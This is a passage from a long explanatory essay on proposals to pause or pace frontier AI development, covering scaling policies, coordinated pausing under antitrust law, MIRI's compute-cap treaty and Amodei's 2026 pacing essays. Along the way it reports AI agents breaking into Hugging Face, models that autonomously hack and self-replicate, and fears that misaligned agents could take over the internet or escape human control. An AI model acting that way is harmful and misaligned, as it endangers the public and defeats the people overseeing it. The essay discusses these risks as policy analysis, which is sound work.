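The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause would be easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come after AI had become dangerous, which is critics' main worry about a conditional pause. To address this, the researcher proposed setting the trigger low, for instance at passing ten of METR's tasks. But if less restrictive conditions attract more support, a low trigger must lose some, so a treaty's designers have to trade its margin of safety against the number of countries and companies willing to accept it.

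### Karnofsky's compromise

Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies. He was at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, when he set out his views on pausing in October 2023. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, even though those interests might have been expected to make him oppose a pause. He saw a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years and thought the world was not ready. If developers built it soon and on roughly the current path, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90%. The pause he had in mind would be global and legally binding, and would cover general improvements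 in AI, the most useful chips and important advances in algorithms. It would lift when developers could clearly take another step with negligible risk of catastrophe, then resume before they went further. He thought this sequence of halts and small steps could plausibly last for decades.

He was much less sure about the pauses that campaigners might get. If only some countries stopped, researchers could move elsewhere. If a ban covered large training runs but not chips or algorithms, AI might advance extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Poor enforcement could drive cautious people out of the field and leave it to less cautious ones. Even so, he thought that a US law against training models larger than the current best would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement or limits on chips. He thought a pause under executive orders that the next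 president was likely to overturn would be bad, though he held both views with low confidence.

Scaling policies were his compromise. Like METR, he thought they could win over people who doubted the risks, and he hoped to include those who cared more about staying ahead of rival countries. All of them could agree that certain findings would justify a pause without having to rule out other grounds for one, and they could revise the conditions later. He considered it most valuable to establish that the world needed to prepare for a pause at all.

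He conceded that governments might treat the companies' policies as sufficient, and said that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. Critics replied that a weak rule can do harm even if it is better than none, because politicians who want to show they have acted may adopt it and move on when they might otherwise have accepted a stronger one.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design of scaling policies, held a similar position. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good, effectively implemented policies might cut risk tenfold. He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that included chips would reduce risk further but would be hard to achieve, and he did not want it to be the only option. He wrote that if protective measures did not improve, the question would be when to pause, not whether to. He expected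 warning signs, and put the chance that Anthropic's next threshold would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%.

Karnofsky, Christiano and the anonymous researcher all believed that some form of worldwide pause would be safer than the conditional arrangements they recommended. They disagreed with pause campaigners largely about what the world would accept, and more political support for a pause could narrow that disagreement.

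Not all of them saw scaling policies as pauses, though. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause had never been "a core goal" of the policies. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices to build on, and create agreement about the risks. Any serious pause would have to come from governments.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that rival developers pause together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines their proposal under US law.

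The scheme starts with evaluations of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research. The other developers are notified and do the same with their own similar models and research. During the pause, developers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place. They resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

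Competitors could overtake a paused developer under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, but not under this arrangement, because they would have to stop when their own models became similar to that developer's. Deciding which models are similar is difficult. If "similar" refers to the amount of training compute, some developers will have to stop work on harmless models. If it refers to the score on the failed test, a developer can continue until someone tests its model.

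Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Felstead found that the legal risk depends on what, if anything, the developers promise each other.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, without any commitment | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with tests by a third party | High |
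| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but uncertain |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None for complying with it |

AI developers who promise each other not to build or release models could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering any justification, and the developers' promise could count as one of those agreements.

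A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat pauses after failed AI tests more charitably, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

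Clear commitments, notices, verification and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. Voluntary pausing avoids this problem, but gives no company a reason to expect that its rivals will stop. A mutual auditor seems a reasonable compromise, but only if there is one, because auditing is profitable and developers could otherwise take their models to a more lenient firm.

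In February 2026, Anthropic removed its implied commitment to pause alone, arguing that it would fall behind less responsible developers, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It later wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead says that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason under current law to advise against such an agreement with competitors. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask for protection for work on AI safety. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, but considers one unlikely in the near term.

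A legal duty would also bring companies' scaling policies closest to what pause campaigners want, because governments would stop development. However, American law would not bind a developer in China. To cover developers in both countries, the US and Chinese governments would have to adopt the same rule and agree on its threshold.

### The same rule with different thresholds

The claim that scaling policies and pause demands can converge could mean that they share a form or that their supporters would accept the same threshold. The first is largely right, because each can be written as a rule to pause when the most capable model reaches some level *T* and resume when developers meet some condition *R*.

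But nearly any position fits that rule. The Future of Life Institute's open letter put *T* just above GPT-4, so the next advance would have crossed it. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can put *T* where no model will ever reach it. Hubinger himself suggested that the best way to get a complete stop was to adopt scaling policies with thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet". Because the rule allows for both a permanent halt and no halt at all, people can accept it without agreeing on when to stop.

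A pause triggered by capability thresholds is still useful when people disagree only about how soon AI will become dangerous. Barten made this point in favor of his treaty. A demand for an immediate pause lacks this advantage.

A shared form doesn't help when people disagree about how much risk to accept. Christiano thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction were not being "responsible", even if their policies had reduced the risk tenfold. Barten's treaty would allow a risk of 0.002% per year for each model. The two figures measure different things, but a government that accepted the first would probably set a much higher *T* than one that insisted on the second. Governments that disagreed about the burden of proof would also reach different decisions in Karnofsky's grey zone.

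Even supporters of scaling policies disagree about when to stop. In October 2023, Karnofsky thought it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and he would have stopped immediately if everyone had shared his views. Christiano thought the risk was still low enough that companies could justify continuing if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to danger. The anonymous researcher would have waited for something like the replication trigger before stopping.

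*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI still used replication as a threshold for holding back a model. It also reported that one frontier model succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse on a simplified replication test. The companies may have had good reasons for the change, and success on a simplified test does not show that a model has met the researcher's 80% condition in the real world. But a government that had agreed to pause when a model met that condition would now be arguing over which test counted with companies that no longer regarded replication as a reason to stop.

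## The case that a conditional pause would come too late

Some critics say that a conditional pause would come too late because of how it is designed. They may mean that its supporters chose the condition to fend off a real pause, or that the supporters are sincere but the people who set the threshold gain from setting it high. They may also mean that even if honest and disinterested people set the threshold, waiting for visible danger would leave too little time to stop. Critics often make these charges together, although each needs different evidence and only the last would count against every trigger.

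### Late by intention

Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards AGI to stop at once, made the harshest accusation. In October 2023 they wrote that many people in AI safety privately agreed with them but publicly endorsed scaling policies. They called this lying, because it led politicians and journalists to believe most of the field saw an acceptable way to continue. They said Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that Christiano's scaling policies helped "safety-wash" scaling, or make it look safer than it was.

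Several readers objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15, because it is more likely to pass, without deceiving anyone. Another asked whether most people at the companies and their funders believed that progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for dishonesty. Karnofsky and Christiano also said openly that autumn that a well-enforced global pause would be safer, which counts against the charge of dishonesty.

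To prove intention, a critic would need something like a memo or a witness showing that a company picked a threshold because it would never have to stop there. Leahy and Gabe cite private conversations with mostly unnamed people. These people reportedly said they would like a stop but thought it infeasible, which is an ordinary reason to compromise. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that opponents can use a conditional proposal to argue against a pause, whatever its designers wanted.

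### Late by incentive

Before the UK's AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed six of them in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers favour an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Soares gave every company an F, though he ranked Anthropic's policy highest and thought it good that companies had begun to name conditions for a pause.

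Soares objected to the companies' default, which was to keep scaling unless some vague condition required them to stop. He called this "a clear recipe for disaster", though he did not accuse the companies of bad faith. He would have worried much less if developers had promised not to scale further unless they really needed to, and had listed the signs that would show such a need. A company in doubt would then stay at its current scale, whereas under the actual default it keeps scaling and also decides for itself whether there is any doubt.

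He therefore wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was creating, so that nobody had to take the company's word that it was being careful. He thought that, in principle, companies should pay a premium for that risk directly to the people who bear it.

In the discussion under his review, one commenter thought it misleading to call Anthropic's 2023 policy a concrete commitment to pause. Before training beyond the next safety level, the company had to meet certain security standards, have its tests ready and publish a definition of the level after that, but it could do all of this whenever it liked. Another commenter replied that a conditional pause should work this way. A developer that meets the standard early never has to stop, which gives it a reason to build safeguards quickly. At the time, a prediction market gave a 35% chance that the security commitments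 would make Anthropic pause for at least a month.

Financial incentives add to the worry. A reader of Leahy and Gabe noted that Anthropic had just accepted Amazon's promise of $4 billion, which gave it a big incentive to conclude that its models had not yet reached the next level.

An incentive to weaken thresholds does not show that any developer has done so. Strong evidence would be developers raising thresholds or softening tests as their models get close, without a good technical reason. The record since 2023 is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped using replication as a threshold for holding back a model, and Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause alone. But in May 2025 Anthropic also tightened its safeguards when the evidence of danger was ambiguous, which is the opposite of what this incentive would encourage. Christiano defended published thresholds on the grounds that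 they at least give outsiders something to criticise, but he agreed that a company's board should not be the only check on changes to them.

A treaty would weaken this objection, because AISIs do not sell models, but would not remove it. A government also gains from a high threshold if its companies lead the field or if it fears that its rival is about to overtake it.

### Late by structure

David Manheim, who had argued for a pause on the largest models in the 2023 debate, replied to the anonymous researcher's case for conditional pauses that engineers and treaty negotiators mean very different things by "the near future". Climate treaties take a decade or more to convene. Nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to start and another three or four to produce a treaty. Even a domestic bill that passed tomorrow might not take effect for months or years. Manheim expected frightening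 advances to speed up the process, as COVID-19 had sped up vaccines, but he still thought governments were badly behind schedule if danger was close.

The researcher agreed that the work had to start immediately and already favoured pushing for a conditional pause, because it would take time to put in place. Under Barten's treaty, governments would likewise negotiate first and halt later. Manheim's point is therefore a strong reason to open talks before the trigger is reached, but a much weaker argument against having a trigger.

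They still disagreed about the period before an agreement takes effect. Manheim wanted a ban on very large models that would begin in two years and last until regulators had a system for judging them, because he did not think anybody could write a clear criterion for too much risk. The researcher asked why he would not settle for banning only models that were dangerous to misuse, since these should be easier to identify and the ban would get far more support. Manheim answered that a general model powerful enough for serious misuse would also pose the risk of a full takeoff, meaning runaway growth in AI capability. He conceded that a conditional pause might come sooner than his proposed ban, because he expected the remaining warning signs within two years. Those two years ended in September 2025 without a ban or a treaty in place.

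### Westover's argument

A treaty that governments sign in good time could still stop development too late. Alek Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, makes this case in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), which criticises a scheme that has become popular in the AI industry. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were unconvinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. The scheme is therefore a conditional pause triggered by a failed safety case.

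Westover imagines a magic box that can always tell correctly whether deploying a model in a certain way would cause direct harm. This sets aside every worry about bad tests. Westover thinks that setting the pace of AI development by the box's answers alone would still be a mistake.

A conditional pause could come too late partly because stopping takes time. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected. For AI, the brakes are government orders, inspections and the cooperation of companies, and nobody has yet used them to stop all frontier development. Supporters of conditional pauses can reply that a low threshold would leave enough time to stop. That is a fair answer if someone can estimate how long stopping would take, and if governments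 will accept a halt before they see any danger.

A pause triggered only by an audit of the model would miss the risk of theft. A company that is close to building a model too dangerous to deploy already has most of what is needed to build it, and someone who steals this can build and deploy the model without an audit. Westover thinks AI companies' security is too poor to prevent this, and cites a case in which outside researchers breached Anthropic's security. Westover does not conclude that the risk of theft alone justifies stopping now, because companies might do better to continue until AI can help secure their systems and then pause. The objection is also weaker against triggers that cover security. METR's original definition of a scaling policy required a halt when security was inadequate, and Scholefield and colleagues would audit security alongside the model.

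Promises to stop later are also hard to believe, because a company can make one without giving anything up yet, whereas its rivals can see what it gives up by stopping now. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, applies this to countries in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiations for an international slowdown to follow. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have development resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

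Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that conditional promises are any easier to get than unconditional ones. Irving is writing about pauses by individual companies, which must also judge what their competitors are likely to do. A conditional promise commits a company to act on such ambiguous evidence, and companies seldom do that. Irving would rather see one frontier company stop its capability research now, on its own terms, and resume if the others do not follow, which makes the condition one for ending the pause rather than starting it.

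Westover also worries that a pause with no set date may catch people unprepared and leave governments too little time to coordinate. A treaty agreed in advance would help a great deal, since the parties would already have inspectors and rules. But they would still have to agree that the trigger had been met, probably for the first time and with a valuable model at stake.

The scheme could also make danger harder to detect. If a bad result stops development, a company has less reason to release its models or to run them on tests where they might misbehave, such as hacking exercises. Outsiders would then know less about the most advanced models and might feel safer than they should. This problem applies to any trigger that depends on what people have seen a model do.

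Westover admits that such a scheme might also pause for too long. An adversary could then build powerful AI first and use it to destroy the countries that had stopped, and everyone would wait longer for AI's benefits. This concern is compatible with the main argument because a rule based only on deployments can easily be too lax at one time and too strict at another. Westover treats the risk as minor, noting that the United States leads China by several months and that much Chinese progress draws on American work, so slower American progress would slow China as well.

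Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, goes further and argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than guarding against stopping too much. Grace thinks that if AI is as useful as its supporters believe, there is little risk that people would take an extremely long time to restart. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of lost benefits, but it doesn't address an adversary who keeps going. Westover, like Lifland, wants an international agreement to deal with that problem.

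### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at MIRI, is the most detailed agreement of this kind. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its restrictions on development would begin when the agreement took effect, regardless of the results of tests on current models.

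| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring, and only with techniques on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
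| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

The main cap is about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, but a separate limit on further training would prevent them from improving the models much. That limit is included because many of the models are already public and governments cannot recall them.

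The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the cap only very slowly. Breaking it faster would require a cluster large enough that inspectors would be looking for it.

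Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers. For training runs between the two main thresholds, developers would hand over their code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The two countries would also form the initial executive council, each with a veto.

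Scher and colleagues call the ban on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think the agreement would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cap could match one that needs about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. A single discovery could also bring about two years' worth of this decline at once, as the transformer did when it cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

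To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

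The agreement limits the computation used to train models as a second choice to limiting what models can do. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the computation in advance and an inspector can check it. The cap therefore applies without waiting for a sign of danger. The agreement also includes tests, and its technical body could pause a permitted run that showed worrying capabilities, but a clean result would not entitle a developer to exceed the cap.

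Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting would make a pause harder to enforce. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive inspections. They would have to do the same once a model can do much of AI research itself, because it could find better algorithms that would make the cap useless. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and states have more time to build secret data centres.

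The agreement's weak point is its cap on training. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative figure because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. A cap set too high would fail without warning, just as a capability threshold set too high would. Their plan may also come too late by its own standard. They wanted to stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, but Westover's suggested stopgaps include a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that purpose. If such a ban is already necessary, limits on training alone are no longer enough.

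Scher and colleagues also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for this agreement, and they propose reaching it in stages. The agreement would take away the United States' lead, sacrifice useful AI and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse, and it could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting the pause include a years-long record of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. So even this pause has a condition that developers would have to meet before they could continue.

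### Who has to prove what

*Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil's paper for the 2023 summit, proposes a similar condition for each new model above a certain size. According to the paper, scaling policies presume that a model is safe until auditors show that it is dangerous, whereas developers in other high-risk industries have to show that a project is safe before starting. On this view, waiting for proof of danger makes no sense when the proof might be a catastrophe. The paper overstates how late the tests were meant to detect danger, since Anthropic had aimed for a sixfold buffer, but it is right about who has to produce the evidence.

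The difference is large whenever evidence is weak. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and an AISI then tests it. If the AISI may halt development only when danger is more likely than not, it needs results that are more than four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If the developer may continue only when the chance of danger is below 1%, it needs results about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer can continue at a 20% risk under the first rule but must stop under the second.

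Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to provide evidence of safety for any model above a certain compute threshold, and proposed an outright cap at a higher threshold. As illustrations, they suggested that a company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting around the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. *Taking control* concedes that, in practice, AI experts do not know how to show that a powerful system is safe.

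Under such a rule, governments would have to refuse every application that depended on this kind of proof until somebody worked out how to provide it. Developers of weaker models could still get approval by showing that their models fail tests for dangerous abilities. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by Righetti that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Once a model does well on the test, its developer can no longer use the result as evidence of safety and has little to replace it.

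Frontier developers have begun to build models that they can't show are too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with a model that might help people make weapons. Its own policy allowed it to add safeguards and continue. If the law had required it to prove that the safeguards kept the risk below a strict limit, it would probably have had to stop. A treaty with this rule would be a conditional pause on paper, but it would probably stop the leading companies on the day it took effect, because it would apply as soon as a developer could no longer show that its model was weak, and the developer could resume only by giving a proof that nobody knows how to give.

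Some people accept the rule but not that result. The anonymous researcher was willing to make companies show that their products were safe, but was not convinced that this implied a pause. A commenter on Soares's review thought the rule safer and probably appropriate, but worried that it might be circular, because researchers might need larger models to produce the evidence required to build them.

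Some supporters of an immediate pause also doubt that regulators and auditors could enforce conditions on development. In his review for MIRI, Soares considered making developers demonstrate that they understood their models before scaling, but mostly thought it not worth pursuing because regulators would find it so hard to implement. Westover expects that, with no principled standard for a safety case, auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and that companies could end up doing the same dangerous work with official approval. A rule that would stop nearly every developer if auditors applied it strictly might therefore stop none in practice. A compute cap leaves auditors much less to decide, which is a large part of its appeal to people who do not trust them to refuse approval.

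## The case for slowing development without halting it

Supporters and critics of a conditional pause disagree about when development should stop. During 2026 the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and many of their staff, instead favored slowing development without stopping it, which they call pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

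### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The world might need to buy time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

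*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

The letter leaves open when anyone should use these tools and how much they should slow development, so people with quite different views could sign it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world had to slow down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would make it widely known that coordination might be needed, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

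akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei all signed, so the signatories include people who run research at companies that would have to slow down together.

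OpenAI backed the letter as a company. It said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" development so that society has time to adapt, Axios reported. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

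### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, Amodei thought that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

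His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support for legal reasons.
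3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would need something like the third step from the start, because at least the United States and China have to sign it. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order, so companies could begin to slow down without a treaty.

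He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

Amodei thinks that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for alignment research, and believes that even an extra year or two of this work before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

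Karnofsky disagreed in October 2023 because he thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of the time. A pause also had uses besides experiments. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and governments could have used it to build up their AISIs. Amodei's argument also concerns the models of 2023. If today's models are worth studying, his argument now supports buying time, and he needs other reasons to prefer pacing to a pause.

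### Five principles for a law

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined what a law might contain. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two principles are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI models helping to improve the next generation of models) and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

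The speed limit is a waiting period. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, argues that self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data, without objection. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which builds the next, without any person understanding the process. Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

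Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model on 1 March and has to wait 90 days before using it for capabilities research. It might sell the model in the meantime, but until 30 May its researchers would have to build the next one with the help of older models. The same wait becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. A company that produced a stronger model once a year couldn't use its newest model for capabilities research about a quarter of the time. If it produced one every month, its researchers would always be working with a model about three generations old.

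The rule has two weak points. A company might improve its models in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant. And since the rule covers only work on capabilities, someone has to decide what counts, which is hard because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators would help with both problems, because they could see how researchers were using the new model. Lifland likes the rule but wants a longer wait, because he estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap.

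### A power to block, compared with a treaty trigger

Amodei would also slow frontier development by stopping developers from training or deploying a model once it reaches a set capability threshold, unless safety and security have improved to match, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He wants the government to be able to stop commercial releases, internal use and frontier training if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. This is close to the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed.

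| Part | Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Law (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A compute threshold as a filter, then audits of each model | Capability thresholds, set against progress in safety and security |
| Judge | A network of AISIs | The government, with tests by public agencies or licensed organisations |
| Action | States must ensure that the developer pauses | The government may block training, internal use or release |
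| Parties | States, including at least the United States and China | Frontier developers subject to US law |
| Resuming | The AISIs must be convinced that the risk is acceptable | Safety and security have caught up with capability |

The treaty and a US law differ most in what they require and whom they bind. The treaty obliges a state to act once the AI safety institutes have made a finding, whereas a government with a power to block could decide not to use that power after the same finding. A US law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. But Congress could pass one without waiting for China, and inspectors would already be at work if the two countries later agreed on a treaty.

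Such a law would turn the central promise of the scaling policies into a legal duty, as Hubinger had hoped. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's leaders now accept a similar principle, that companies should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. Amodei opposes a pause, but under the law he is asking for, a government could in effect impose one in its territory by using the power against every company's most advanced model at once.

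Lifland wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. That would protect companies, but if training continued during a review, the model might be finished before officials reached a decision. He thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

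### Anthropic's own delays

As an experiment, Anthropic will itself wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve later models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait four to six times as long.

The company also delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said he wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

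The delay probably does little to slow AI, because research continued in the meantime and Lifland puts the gain at a few days. It matters more as a precedent. In February Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause alone because it feared falling behind, but nine months later it accepted a delay on its own. Investors did not seem to mind. ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence. But because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when it ends, the delay shows only that a company can slow down when it wants to.

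### Reasons for rejecting a pause

In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a promise of a conditional pause, triggered by Anthropic's own opinion.

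The worry about authoritarian states is a serious objection to an American pause. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year halt could easily erase the lead. Westover replies that slower American progress would slow China too. Lifland and colleagues explain that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill, meaning to use as teachers for their own, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's own defence of pacing as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. It is uncertain how long the United States could halt without losing its lead. A treaty that also bound China would largely remove the objection, provided that each side could tell whether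 the other was complying.

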